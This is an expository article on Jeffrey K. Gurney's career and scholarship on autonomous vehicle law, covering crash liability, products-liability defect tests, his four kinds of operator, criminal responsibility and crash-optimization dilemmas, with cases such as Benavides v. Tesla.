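# Jeffrey K. Gurney's career and writing on autonomous vehicle law

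## Gurney's education and legal career, and the law behind the writings

Jeffrey K. Gurney is an American lawyer in Greenville, South Carolina, who has written since 2013 on how the law should treat self-driving cars. His main works are *Sue My Car Not Me* (2013), on who pays after a crash; *Driving into the Unknown* (2015), on criminal law; *Crashing into the Unknown* (2016), on crashes the vehicle cannot avoid; "Imputing Driverhood," a chapter in Lin, Abney and Jenkins's *Robot Ethics 2.0* (2017); and *Automated Vehicle Law*, a guide for practitioners that the American Bar Association published in 2020. A later chapter, *Unintended Externalities of Highly Automated Vehicles* (2022), covers side effects on areas ranging from organ donation to the airline business.

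In these writings, an autonomous vehicle is one whose computer can drive for all or part of a trip. Gurney's book uses the term "automated vehicle" instead. The operator is the person using the vehicle, whether or not they are watching the road.

### Education and practice

In the author's note to the 2016 *Albany Law Review* article, Gurney lists a B.S. and a B.A. from Coastal Carolina University (2011), a J.D. from the University of South Carolina School of Law (2014), and a clerkship with Timothy M. Cain, a federal trial judge in South Carolina. The firm biography, Nelson Mullins' *Jeffrey K. Gurney*, instead lists two B.A.s, in economics and political science, and dates the clerkship to 2014–2016. According to the biography, Gurney was also technology editor of the *South Carolina Law Review*, worked as a research assistant, and tutored students in torts, the law of civil wrongs other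 than breach of contract.

After the clerkship, Gurney spent two years as an associate at Thomas, Fisher, Sinclair & Edwards in Greenville and earned a master's degree in tax law at the University of Alabama (2018). By September 2018 he was an associate at Nelson Mullins Riley & Scarborough, a large firm with roots in South Carolina. He became a partner there in January 2022. According to a Nelson Mullins press release (2025), he chairs the firm's Private Entities and Transactions Team.

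Gurney's practice is mainly corporate. The author line under *Practice Implications for the Rise of Automated Vehicles* (2018), a blog post Gurney wrote for young South Carolina lawyers, listed mergers and acquisitions, corporate governance, nonprofit law, taxation and complex estate planning. It listed no vehicle work, even though the post was about automated vehicles. A few months later, in February 2019, Gurney gave a half-hour talk to the state bar on civil liability for automated vehicle crashes. The firm's notice, Nelson Mullins' *SC Bar 2019 Tort Law Update* (2019), mentions work with motor vehicle manufacturers and distributors.

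The fullest description of Gurney's vehicle practice is in Who's on the Move's *Jeff Gurney elected to Nelson Mullins Partnership* (2021). According to this notice, he helps companies and government bodies understand the rules for connected and automated vehicles, limit their liability when they build or deploy them, handle the data, and form joint ventures. The description is worded like a firm announcement and mentions no clients or cases. His current firm biography lists automated vehicle law last of five areas, and its formal list of practice areas has no entry for vehicles. It is unclear how much of his working time he spends on vehicle law.

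Nelson Mullins Riley & Scarborough LLP acts for "a vast array of motor vehicle manufacturers" and is increasingly active in driverless cars, according to its entry in The Legal 500, a directory of law firms. Another Legal 500 profile lists Tesla and Toyota among the firm's clients and mentions lead-counsel work for Ford in collision cases. Neither entry connects Gurney with those cases. The order of events may still matter to readers of his scholarship, because its best-known proposals put more liability on manufacturers. Gurney published the three articles and the 2017 chapter before joining the firm, and the book afterwards.

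### How the interest began

Gurney published the first article a year before receiving a law degree, so the interest began in law school or earlier. The published biographies contain no account of what prompted it.

They do place Gurney near someone with the same interest, F. Patrick Hubbard, a professor of tort law at the University of South Carolina who was writing about robots in those years. In April 2012, Hubbard's paper on injuries from "sophisticated robots" was on the program of We Robot, a conference in Miami. Blackman (2012) published notes on the remarks of the discussant, Samir Chopra, as *Regulation of Liability For Risks of Physical Injury From "Sophisticated Robots"*. Several difficulties in the notes later recurred in the driverless-car literature: how to prove that a design was defective and caused the harm, how to divide fault among component suppliers, and whether an owner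 might answer for a robot as an employer does for an employee. Hubbard expanded the paper into a long article, *Sophisticated Robots* (2014), which concludes that existing law balances safety and innovation well enough.

In his 2016 author's note, Gurney thanks Hubbard, among others, for suggestions and edits, and in the article he cites Hubbard's earlier work on Asimov's laws of robotics. Some influence seems likely, but it would be a guess to say that the whole project began in Hubbard's classroom. The thanks concern the 2016 article, and the firm biography does not name the professor whom Gurney assisted. In his own author's note, Hubbard credits a different research assistant and does not mention Gurney.

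### Cars and rules, 2012 to 2014

Nobody could buy a self-driving car when Gurney began to write, but the technology had improved quickly. In 2004 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, held a 142-mile race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert, and every entrant failed soon after the start. A year later, by Gurney's count, four of twenty-three entrants completed a 132-mile course.

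Google then took up the work. It first planned to have a person ready to take over, but concluded that people could not be trusted to do so. In May 2014 it showed a prototype with no steering wheel. By the end of 2015 its cars had driven more than two million miles and had been in seventeen accidents. Gurney, relying on a Bloomberg report, attributed all seventeen to other drivers.

Nevada passed the first law on driverless cars in 2011. Florida and California followed in 2012, and Michigan and the District of Columbia had passed their own by the time of the Albany article. These laws allowed testing on public roads, and most required an easy way for the operator to retake control. They included almost nothing about who pays after a crash. Gurney found one exception, a Michigan provision that limits a carmaker's liability when someone else adds self-driving equipment to its vehicle.

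At the federal level, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road-safety agency, issued a preliminary policy statement in 2013. It sorted vehicles into five levels:

| Level | Name | What the vehicle does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | Nothing on its own | Controls everything and watches the road |
| 1 | Function-specific automation | One or more functions, each working separately | Keeps overall control |
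| 2 | Combined function automation | At least two main controls, such as steering and speed, working together | Still watches the road |
| 3 | Limited self-driving | All safety-critical functions, in certain traffic or conditions | May look away, but must take over when conditions change |
| 4 | Full self-driving | All safety-critical functions and all monitoring, for the whole trip | Need not be available to drive |

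The step from Level 2 to Level 3 matters greatly for liability because at Level 3 the person is allowed to stop watching. Gurney placed the technology of 2016 between the two. NHTSA thought it too early to write regulations and advised against using self-driving vehicles on public roads except for tests. The UNC School of Government's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicle Technology and the Law* explains that the scale now in use comes from the Society of Automotive Engineers, runs from 0 to 5, and was adopted by NHTSA in 2016.

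### Negligence

In 2013, no statute directly addressed driverless crashes, so a court hearing a case about one would have had to start from ordinary accident law.

In an ordinary accident, a driver might glance at a phone and run into the back of a car waiting at a red light. To win a negligence suit, the person in the front car must prove that the driver owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the injury, and that the law gives damages for the loss. Duty is easy to prove because drivers owe other road users reasonable care. To decide on breach, the court asks what a reasonable person would have done.

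Hubbard also explains negligence in terms of cost. A person is negligent if they run a risk when the foreseeable accident costs exceed the cost of a feasible safety measure that would have prevented them. Leaving a phone in a pocket costs next to nothing, while a rear-end collision can cost many thousands of dollars. Even after a heavy discount for the odds that any one glance at the phone ends in a crash, the accident costs are larger. The court considers what the driver could foresee and do at the time, and ignores knowledge or technology that arrived later.

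Tort law of this kind applies only after somebody is hurt. A driver who goes twenty miles an hour over the limit and hits nobody owes no damages, as Hubbard notes, though the state can still fine the driver. Criminal and traffic rules, the subject of Gurney's 2015 article, can apply without an injury.

Negligence law suits today's roads because people do the driving and their errors cause most accidents. Gurney put the share at ninety percent in 2016 and about ninety-five percent in 2018. In the 2018 post, Gurney expected plaintiffs' lawyers to use the shift of control from drivers to vehicles to bring new claims against manufacturers, who also have more money than the usual at-fault driver. The post told young lawyers who depend on crash cases to consider other work as well. Gurney treated the question of whether a shift of control is enough to shift legal responsibility as still under debate.

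### Products liability and the three kinds of defect

If the driver in the example had been watching the road and had braked in time, but the brakes had failed, the injured person would have a weak claim against the driver and might sue the car's manufacturer. Products liability is the law that makes sellers and manufacturers pay for harm from defective products. The plaintiff must show that the product had a defect and that the defect caused the injury. The following paragraphs use Hubbard's account of the rules, which relies largely on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, adopted this influential summary of the law in 1997.

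A manufacturing defect is a fault that makes one unit differ from the manufacturer's own specification. If the specification calls for four bolts and a car has three, the car is defective, however good the factory's inspections were. This is strict liability, which does not require proof of negligence.

A product has a warning defect when the seller omits reasonable instructions or warnings that would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Sellers must generally warn of a serious, foreseeable risk if a significant number of users will not know of it. They need not warn that a paring knife is sharp, for example. A plaintiff also does not win merely by proposing a better warning after the accident.

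A design defect is a fault in the design itself, so every unit built to that design shares it. Two tests compete here.

Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk and its omission left the product not reasonably safe. The test again compares accident cost (AC) with safety cost (SC), this time for a whole product line. Hubbard uses the example of a shoulder harness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a harness adds $30 to the cost of each car and the company sells a million cars. The safety cost is $30 million. If the harness would prevent 200 serious injuries over the life of those cars, at an average cost of $500,000, the accident cost is $100 million. Because this exceeds the safety cost, a car without the harness has a defective design. A fuller calculation would also count any loss of usefulness and any new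 dangers from the harness.

Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. This test is simpler to argue to a jury, and it works well for some failures, such as failed brakes, because everybody expects brakes to work. It works badly where buyers have no settled expectation, for instance about how the front of a car should crumple in an off-center collision at fifty miles an hour. The risk-utility test can deal with that question, but it requires engineers to testify. Hubbard, drawing on the products-liability scholar David Owen, reported in 2014 that a dwindling number of states still used consumer expectations as a separate test. Elsewhere, they were mostly one factor in the risk-utility test.

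Software is hard to classify under this scheme. According to Blackman's notes, Chopra distinguished at the 2012 conference between a fault in a robot's design, which would call for a cost-benefit test, and a fault in how somebody coded it, which would bring strict liability. But a coding error is present in every car with the same program, so it looks much more like a design defect than a manufacturing defect such as a missing bolt.

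Hubbard did not think such puzzles called for a new system. Brookings' *Products Liability and Driverless Cars* took much the same view, arguing that existing tort and contract law was adequate, with a few narrow exceptions, and that broad new liability statutes were unnecessary.

### Comparative fault

When an injured person is partly to blame, comparative fault reduces their recovery by their share of the blame. If the damages are $100,000 and the jury assigns the plaintiff thirty percent of the fault, the plaintiff gets $70,000. Many states also bar any recovery once the plaintiff's share passes about half. A few keep the older rule of contributory negligence, under which any fault by the plaintiff defeats the claim.

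This is an obvious defense for a manufacturer whenever the operator of a partly automated car should have been watching the road. *Manufacturers Won't Bear All Liability For Driverless* (2019), by the large corporate law firm Skadden, describes a driver who had stopped watching the road entirely and missed a seven-second window to avoid the collision. Skadden therefore expected the driver's own fault to remain an issue in semi-autonomous crashes. It also expected plaintiffs to answer that such systems lull drivers into a false sense of security, and cited *Hudson v. Tesla*, in which a driver sued after his car, with its driving system on, hit a parked car on the highway at full speed.

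## The 2013 article on who pays when a self-driving car crashes

In 2013 the *University of Illinois Journal of Law, Technology & Policy* published *Sue My Car Not Me*. It was a "note," the American term for a law review article by a student. In the abstract, which a 2014 blog post titled *Legal status of autonomous vehicles US* reproduces, Gurney argues that when a car crashes while driving itself, the manufacturer of the self-driving technology should be liable, because the technology probably caused the crash. He argues that liability should then "shift back" to the operator to the extent that the operator could have prevented the crash.

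Injured people could already sue manufacturers under products liability law, but Gurney wanted a change because he thought these claims would often fail, or cost too much to bring, when software caused the crash. He restated much of this reasoning in the 2016 article. As an invented example, suppose a car is driving itself at 45 miles an hour. Its software mistakes a stalled delivery van for part of the roadside, and the car hits the van without braking. The van driver, still in the seat, suffers a back injury and sues the car's manufacturer.

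### Why a software error is hard to sue over

The van driver would prefer to prove a manufacturing defect, because liability is then strict. But the car ran the same code as every other car of its model, so it matches its specification. Gurney concluded that a plaintiff was unlikely to win on this theory even when a bug had caused the crash.

Some software errors do make a vehicle depart from its specification. John Villasenor, who wrote the 2014 Brookings paper on driverless cars, imagined a company that accidentally ships one vehicle with prototype braking software containing a flaw that the market version lacks. Such mix-ups are probably rare compared with errors that a whole fleet shares. Years after the early articles, Rustad was still arguing in *Products Liability for Software Defects in Driverless Cars* (2022) that products liability had to evolve to cover software errors.

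A plaintiff who cannot identify the defect can also use the malfunction doctrine, which lets a court infer a defect from the failure itself. For example, if a new car's steering locks on a straight road, that suggests a defect even if nobody finds the broken part. The *Restatement (Third)* allows the inference when the accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and other causes do not fully explain it.

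Both conditions would give the van driver trouble. Human drivers hit stalled vehicles too, so a collision is weaker evidence of a defect than locked steering. The manufacturer could also blame mud on a sensor, a software update the owner skipped, a bad repair, or someone nudging the wheel. The van driver would need evidence against each of these, and much of it would be in data the manufacturer is best able to interpret. Gurney thought the doctrine's limits would make manufacturing defect claims useless and push plaintiffs toward design defect claims.

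The consumer-expectations test looks like the easier of the two design-defect tests for the van driver, since most people would expect a self-driving car to stop for a van. Gurney noted that exaggerated publicity could even lead jurors to expect cars that never crash. But some of the states that still use the test limit it to simple products. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court reserved it for cases in which everyday experience is enough to judge the design without experts. A lower California court later held that an airbag fell outside everyday experience, and driving software very likely would too.

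That leaves the risk-utility test, under which the van driver must propose a better design, such as an extra sensor, an improved method of classifying objects, or a rule that makes the car slow down whenever it cannot identify what is ahead. The van driver must also show that the change was feasible and would have prevented the crash at a reasonable cost. The manufacturer will answer that a car built that way would brake for shadows and cause rear-end collisions. A jury cannot settle this argument without experts, probably in several fields.

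Gurney's main practical complaint was that those experts cost too much, which he thought would make it infeasible to hold the manufacturer liable for many crashes. The law professor David Vladeck had the same worry and called the expense potentially daunting for an individual plaintiff. American plaintiffs usually bear most of such costs themselves. In a hypothetical case where the experts cost $100,000 and the back injury is worth $40,000, the van driver would lose money even after winning. If the injury were worth $4 million, hiring the experts would make sense. The complaint therefore applies mainly to ordinary crashes with moderate injuries.

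A recent decision supports the point about needing experts, at least in one court. A woman blamed the touchscreen of a 2021 Tesla for making her lose control of the car. A federal judge in New York ruled for Tesla without a trial because she offered no expert testimony, which the court held is required for claims about complex software and vehicle-control systems (Insurance Journal, 2026). The article does not explain why she had none, and cost is only one possible reason.

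### Warnings and defenses

If the company knew its software had trouble with stationary vehicles, the van driver could also argue that the company should have warned the car's owner. But a manufacturer can protect itself by warning about nearly everything. Villasenor quoted a Mercedes-Benz notice that tells drivers with automatic braking to always pay attention to traffic. That notice suits someone who is still driving, but it would be odd in a car marketed as letting its owner read during the trip.

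Villasenor was more interested in what happens after the sale. If the company learned of the stalled-vehicle problem only once the cars were on the road, its duty to warn owners would be less settled than its duty at the time of sale, although many states had made their rules stricter since the *Restatement (Third)*. A software company can also send out a repair. It then has to choose between releasing it quickly and testing it properly, and a mistake either way could bring a lawsuit.

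Gurney discussed two defenses. In the state-of-the-art defense, the manufacturer argues that no safer design was technologically feasible when it made the car. This could work well for early vehicles, whose sensors and software improved from year to year. In the comparative fault defense, the manufacturer argues that the operator should have been watching and should have braked. Gurney wanted courts to handle this defense differently than in ordinary crashes, and he used four kinds of operator to explain how.

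### The four operators

*Product Liability and the Self-Driving Car* (2017), a blog post by the injury law firm William Mattar, P.C., quotes the definitions at length. The table applies them to the van crash, along with the division of responsibility Gurney proposes in his abstract.

| Operator | In the van crash | Who should pay |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled: cannot drive an ordinary car because of a physical disability | A blind person cannot see the van | The manufacturer |
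| Diminished capabilities: an elderly or intoxicated person, or a minor | An intoxicated person notices the van too late | The manufacturer, in part |
| Distracted: chooses to do something else and relies on the car | A commuter is reading a book | The manufacturer, in part |
| Attentive: watches the road as an ordinary driver would | A nervous owner sees the van in good time | The operator, in most crashes |

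An ordinary jury would probably reverse the order of the commuter and the nervous owner, blaming the commuter for reading and sympathizing with the owner for trying to be careful. Gurney thought this would defeat a major purpose of self-driving cars, which is to free people to do other things while they travel. If reading a book made operators pay more, they would not dare to read. He therefore argued that courts should consider whether operators were able to prevent the accident, not what they were doing before it.

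This distinction is less firm than it looks. The blind operator could not have prevented the crash whatever happened during the trip, but the commuter could have seen the van as well as anyone if the book had been closed. A court therefore cannot decide whether the commuter was "able" to prevent the crash without first deciding whether reading was acceptable, which is a question about conduct. The distinction depends on a prior judgment that people in self-driving cars may look away. That judgment is easy to defend for a car that needs no human help, but much harder for one that may need it at any moment.

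The proposal also gives owners a reason not to watch the road. An owner who watches will sometimes prevent a crash, but bears most of the liability when one happens anyway, while an owner who is reading a book bears less. After a crash, the operator would have a financial reason to claim to have been reading, and the manufacturer would have a reason to show that the operator was watching the road. A camera facing the driver might settle what happened, but attentive owners would still bear more of the liability.

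Gurney defines the disabled operator as someone who can take control of the car but cannot do so safely. A vehicle at NHTSA's Level 3 relies on a person to take over when conditions change, which a blind person traveling alone cannot do safely. Making the manufacturer pay seems right if it sold the car for that use, but less so if it sold the car only for sighted drivers and said so clearly. The category fits best at Level 4, where nobody has to be available to drive.

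### Whether watching the road is enough

Gurney's treatment of the attentive operator depends on the factual premise that a person who is watching can foresee the accident and prevent it. In the van crash, whether that is true depends partly on distance. A car at 45 miles an hour covers 66 feet a second. A gentle stop from that speed takes roughly 225 feet, and an emergency stop on a dry road roughly 100.

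Until the car is about 225 feet from the van, the nervous owner has no reason to think anything is wrong, because a properly working car might not have begun to brake yet. By 100 feet it is too late to stop. The car covers the distance between those points in about two seconds. In that time the owner must notice that the car is not slowing, decide that it is not going to, and get a foot to the brake. Some people would manage it. An owner who braked before the 225-foot point would more or less be driving the car, and would get little from the automation.

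An owner who distrusted the car from the start would have more time to react, as would one whose car drifted slowly out of its lane. The premise therefore holds for only some failures, so it is a weak basis for a general rule that attentive operators pay for most crashes.

Evidence on real drivers further weakens the premise. Judicature's *The Cars of the Future Are Headed to Your Courtroom*, an article for judges, cites a 2016 study in which drivers took about 40 seconds to retake control after an alarm, long enough to travel half a mile at 45 miles an hour. That delay is probably more typical of people who had mentally disengaged from driving than of people who were watching closely, but the first group seems to grow with use. MTLR's *Driving Uncertainty* describes a four-week field trial by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, in which people became more likely to disengage from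 driving and to take both hands off the wheel the longer they used partial automation. An operator who is attentive in the first week may become distracted by the fourth without deciding to.

### Villasenor's confidence in existing law

The note had some influence on other writers. A student at Southwestern Law School thanked Gurney for inspiring the title of their comment, and Gurney's later articles build on the note. Its larger claim, that courts and legislatures needed to change who bears the cost, was more contested.

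Villasenor took the opposite position, arguing that products liability had adapted to new technology many times in half a century and would do so again. His example was electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. NHTSA estimated that it saved more than 2,200 lives from 2008 to 2010, and it raised no questions that courts could not answer. He also thought the threat of lawsuits under existing precedent gave manufacturers a strong incentive to make their products safe.

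Stability control is an imperfect precedent because the person it helps is still driving. Villasenor addressed shared control directly, imagining a driver who fails to take over in time when the car needs help "on short notice." The injured party argues that the car should have warned the driver earlier. The manufacturer replies that an earlier warning would have required expensive sensors and gained almost no time. A court can decide such a case with the risk-utility test, and Villasenor seems right that it requires no new doctrine.

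But this reply does not resolve Gurney's complaint about cost, because Villasenor's example is the sort of dispute that needs experts on both sides. If people with moderate injuries cannot afford to bring such a case, the law's answer does not help them, and the incentive on manufacturers is weaker than Villasenor supposed. Two law professors later went further than either of them, arguing in *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* that a new legal regime will fit these accidents better than negligence and product defect do.

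*Litigating Partial Autonomy*, by Cassandra Burke Robertson (2024), is a more useful comparison for the partly automated cars that people actually bought. Automakers maintain that their systems require constant human oversight and that the driver is therefore fully responsible when one fails. Robertson argues that this is probably wrong about both what the law is and what it should be. The companies worked hard to make the public trust these features, and when that trust is misplaced, products liability offers a way to share the responsibility.

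Gurney's test depends on what the operator could have done. Robertson also considers what the company did to make the operator relax, which seems to fit the evidence on disengagement better. Under Robertson's approach, the commuter who was reading a book could argue that the company shares the blame, but would still bear some of it for reading. The nervous owner would not face more liability for being careful.

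### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A Florida jury considered some of these ideas in a case about a Tesla crash. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S near Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot can steer and control speed, but the driver must keep watching the road, so the case concerned driver assistance, not a driverless car. McGee dropped his phone, and when he reached down for it, the car went through a stop sign at the end of the road and hit a parked SUV at about 60 miles an hour. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee had been pressing the accelerator, and Tesla argued that he alone was to blame.

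In August 2025 the federal jury assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, including about $43 million from Tesla, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla asked the trial court to throw out the verdict or order a new trial. A jury verdict does not bind other courts even if it survives every challenge, so the case is better evidence of how jurors may reason than of what the law is.

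McGee was a distracted operator in Gurney's sense, and the jury held "the manufacturer, in part" liable. But the verdict only loosely agrees with Gurney. He wanted courts to disregard what the operator was doing before the crash, while this jury put two thirds of the blame on McGee, who was looking for his phone. The jury was also dividing fault between two parties who had hurt bystanders, rather than reducing the damages of an operator who had sued. The result is closer to Robertson's shared responsibility, particularly because the plaintiffs had argued that Tesla oversold Autopilot.

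Gurney's account of the claims proved more accurate. Tesla sought judgment before trial on several theories, including manufacturing defect, and only design defect and failure to warn reached the jury. The pretrial opinion in *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc.* also shows how much depended on experts. The plaintiffs' two experts, Moore and Mary Cummings, criticized the system that monitors the driver's attention and Tesla's willingness to let Autopilot run on unsuitable roads. Moore also criticized the cruise control and the release of unfinished software, and Cummings criticized the collision warning and emergency braking. Tesla challenged their testimony, and the plaintiffs challenged that of a Tesla expert, Ryan Harrington. A claim worth many millions over a death can pay for such a dispute, but the van driver with a $40,000 back injury would need some of the same experts.

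## The 2015 and 2016 articles on crime and unavoidable crashes

In *Driving into the Unknown* (*Wake Forest Journal of Law & Policy*, 2015), Gurney asked whom the state should punish when a car breaks the law while driving itself, a different question from the one before the *Benavides* jury, which had to decide who should pay for a crash. Hockstad and Fisher (2022) cite the article in *Policing the Future*, a brief written for Alabama, and a National Academies Press volume also cites it. Gurney restated the article's main points in *Crashing into the Unknown* (2016), where he took a position that would often leave nobody to punish.

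### Who commits the offense

For most crimes, the prosecution must prove a guilty act and a guilty mind, meaning that the defendant acted purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently. Many traffic offenses require only the act, so a driver who never looked at the speedometer is still guilty of speeding. Douma and Sarah Aue Palodichuk (2012) had already pointed out that traffic law mixes strict-liability offenses such as speeding with others that require intent or depend on a person being "in control" of the vehicle.

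An operator who reads while the car drives fits badly into either group. In Stanford CIS's *When Driverless Cars Break the Law*, the law professor Ryan Calo said of finding a guilty mind, "If you're not driving the car, it's going to be difficult." Strict liability doesn't require a guilty mind, but it still requires an act, and the operator did not run the red light.

Gurney called it antiquated to punish operators for what a car does in autonomous mode, and thought it served few if any of the purposes of punishment. Deterrence is the clearest example, because a fine may persuade a speeding driver to slow down next time, but a passenger can only stop using the automation in response, and Gurney expected the automation to be safer than a human driver. Operators would still be responsible for offenses they commit while driving, for the results of their modifications to the car, and for failing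 to retake control when they know it is malfunctioning.

Punishing the car also makes little sense. Gless, Silverman and Weigend argue in *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?* that robots are unsuitable for criminal punishment, mainly because they cannot conceive of themselves as morally responsible.

In the 2015 article, Gurney traced violations in autonomous mode to the manufacturer's programming, but in 2016 proposed complete criminal immunity for manufacturers. A company cannot go to prison, and it is hard to say which employee should be punished. A manager who chose to program the car to minimize harm meant well and knew nothing of the particular crash, which might happen years later. If a car breaks a traffic law because it malfunctions, anyone it hurts can sue. A car might also cross the center line by design to avoid a child. A human driver who did the same could plead necessity,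 a defense for people who break the law to prevent a greater and imminent harm.

These arguments work better for homicide than for traffic tickets. A company can pay a fine, and the manager's good intentions are irrelevant to an offense that requires no guilty mind. Suppose a malfunctioning car runs a red light but hits nobody, so there is no plaintiff. The operator was reading and the manufacturer is immune, so nobody is held responsible for the violation. Yet traffic enforcement exists partly to catch dangerous driving before it hurts someone.

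Westbrook's *The Google Made Me Do It* (2017) would leave minor infractions and strict-liability offenses with the human operator, who could try to recover the cost of strict-liability offenses from the manufacturer. Liability for crimes of intent would depend on proof of the required mental state, and a manufacturer might be liable for negligent homicide, depending on the facts. This approach gives the police someone to ticket, but Gurney called this result antiquated, and few operators would sue a carmaker over a small fine.

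Widen and Koopman (2023), in *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law*, raise more serious cases, such as a car that drives fast enough for the speeding to be a felony and never asks the operator to take over. They conclude that existing law is insufficient, contrary to what the industry says.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is consistent with Gurney's view of the operator but not with his view of the manufacturer. The person in the driving seat, the "user-in-charge," is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, but can lose that immunity by not taking over within the time allowed after the car requests it. Each authorized vehicle must also have a company that is responsible for how it drives. Regulators can fine the company or suspend its authorization. The company commits a crime if it gives regulators false safety information or withholds what they need,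 and the penalties are heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. This offense concerns what people at the company knew and concealed, so it largely avoids Gurney's problem of finding a guilty mind behind a crash that nobody foresaw. The government planned to have the full scheme in force in the second half of 2027.

In July 2026, Assembly Bill 1777 gave California police the power to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Before that, according to Everhem's blog post *The Ghost Behind the Wheel Gets a Ticket*, police could stop the car and contact the company but could not issue a standard ticket. The post calls the new notices citations, but the statute's term is "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance." The manufacturer must report each notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. The notice carries no fine of its own,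 but the department can restrict or suspend the company's permit. So even when a car runs a red light and hurts nobody, the department has a record it can act on.

### Six crashes that a car cannot avoid

Most of *Crashing into the Unknown* concerns the crash-optimization algorithm, the part of a vehicle's program that decides what or whom to hit when a crash cannot be avoided. Gurney uses six cases, all of which other writers had raised in some form:

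- The Shopping Cart Problem: a car's brakes fail in a parking lot, and it must hit a baby carriage, a full shopping cart or a grocery store. Calo had imagined the headline if a car chose the baby.
- The Motorcycle Problem: the car must hit either a rider with a helmet or a rider without one. Noah Goodall, a transportation researcher, and Patrick Lin, a philosopher, had both discussed this case.
- The Car Problem: the brakes fail at an intersection, and the car must hit a Mercedes or a Jeep. Gurney takes this from Lin.
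- The Tunnel Problem: a child trips in front of a narrow tunnel, and the car must kill either the child or its own occupant. Jason Millar, who writes on robot ethics, devised it.
- The Bridge Problem: a school bus drifts into the car's lane on a narrow bridge, and the car must hit the bus or drive off. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, introduced it in *The New Yorker* in 2012.
- The Trolley Problem: a human driver is about to kill five pedestrians, and the car can take over and swerve, killing one. Lin adapted this from thought experiments by the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson.

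Gurney applies utilitarian and Kantian ethics to these cases. An act utilitarian chooses the act that produces the most happiness in the particular situation, which in a crash means the least total harm. A rule utilitarian follows the rule that would produce the most happiness if everyone accepted it. Kantian ethics forbids acts that a person could not will everyone to perform, and it forbids treating people merely as a means to someone else's ends.

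### The motorcyclists and the two cars

Gurney cites NHTSA figures showing that helmets reduce a motorcyclist's risk of death by at least 22 percent and of brain injury by at least 41 percent. If a car must hit one of two motorcyclists and only one wears a helmet, an act utilitarian would therefore have it hit the helmeted rider, who is more likely to survive. A rule utilitarian would object that this rewards people for riding without a helmet, and would prefer a rule that protects helmet wearers. Gurney thinks Kant's ethics doesn't resolve the choice, since the car must hit a person either way.

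The rule utilitarian's objection depends on riders responding to how cars are programmed. Later in the same article, Gurney doubts that many would. While humans still drive most vehicles, a rider is safer with a helmet whatever the self-driving cars do. If he is right, the objection is much weaker, at least in the early years. It would still be unfair to hit someone because they took precautions, but that is not a utilitarian argument.

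In the Car Problem, an autonomous car must hit either a 2015 Mercedes E-Class or a 2011 Jeep Liberty, each carrying only a driver. The Mercedes had a top safety award, but Gurney supposes that the Jeep, being larger, could better withstand the impact, and it would cost less to repair. A new Mercedes cost at least $52,650, and a used Jeep about $11,600. An act-utilitarian car would weigh all of this and anything it could detect about the drivers, such as age, since a 70-year-old is three times as likely to die in a crash as a 20-year-old. A rule utilitarian would refuse to target the safer car, because doing so would discourage people from buying safe cars. Kant's ethics again does not determine which car to hit.

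Gurney does not say which car the act utilitarian would hit, but a calculation that gave proper weight to injuries might favor hitting the Mercedes, even though it is the more expensive car. Both cars are crossing the intersection, so the self-driving car would probably strike one of them in the side. The Jeep was particularly weak in side impacts, and its test predicted broken ribs or internal injuries for the driver.

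Another of Gurney's examples shows a problem with cars that value everything in money. A car must either kill a person or crash into a Boeing 787, which sold for $116 million on average. If the crash had a ten percent chance of destroying the plane, the expected loss would be $11.6 million. The Environmental Protection Agency valued a life at $9.1 million, the highest of the three government figures Gurney gives, so an act-utilitarian car would kill the person. At that value, it would do so whenever the risk to the plane was above about eight percent. A Kantian car would hit the plane, whatever its price. Gurney admits the situation is unrealistic, but the same arithmetic would apply to any sufficiently expensive property.

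### What liability would encourage

Manufacturers would also think about lawsuits. Gurney isolates the effect of price by replacing the Jeep with a Toyota Camry, which is a sedan like the Mercedes but costs $22,970. A manufacturer that expects to pay for the damage saves money if its car hits the Camry. Gurney worries that manufacturers might program cars to "protect" the rich.

The incentive is real but probably weak when people may die. The two cars differ in price by about $30,000. With a life valued at $9.1 million, raising the risk of death by only a third of a percentage point would cancel the saving. But tort damages also cover lost earnings, so killing a highly paid driver usually costs more than killing a poorly paid one. That could favor the rich even if the software ignored the price of the cars.

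The law scholar Hin-Yan Liu writes about autonomous vehicles' "structural discrimination", a useful term for this problem. A human driver who swerves toward the cheaper car makes that choice once, in a panic. If a manufacturer programs the choice, every car with the software repeats it, and the same group of people is harmed each time.

The Trolley Problem creates a different incentive, because a manufacturer that wanted to avoid liability would leave the human driver in control. American law generally imposes no duty to rescue a stranger. The driver is responsible if the car leaves him or her in control and five people die, but the manufacturer is responsible if the car takes over and kills one person. Gurney thinks the result could be similar even if the car could save all five by hitting an empty parked car, since the manufacturer would then have to pay for the parked car.

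Products liability law may reduce this incentive. Gurney imagines a driver who faints and whose hands have been off the wheel for more than five seconds. He thinks a court would likely find the design defective if the car could safely have taken over but did not. The incentive to do nothing is therefore strongest where intervening would hurt somebody else.

### Would the car drive off the bridge?

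Gurney's answer to the Bridge Problem is harder to follow. The bus driver caused the danger, and a reasonable driver has no duty to avoid a collision by dying, so Gurney concludes that the manufacturer would probably not be negligent if the car hit the bus. He also thinks the design would probably not be defective. The occupant's family would be far more likely to sue if the car drove off the bridge. Yet he predicts that a manufacturer trying to limit its liability would program the car to drive off.

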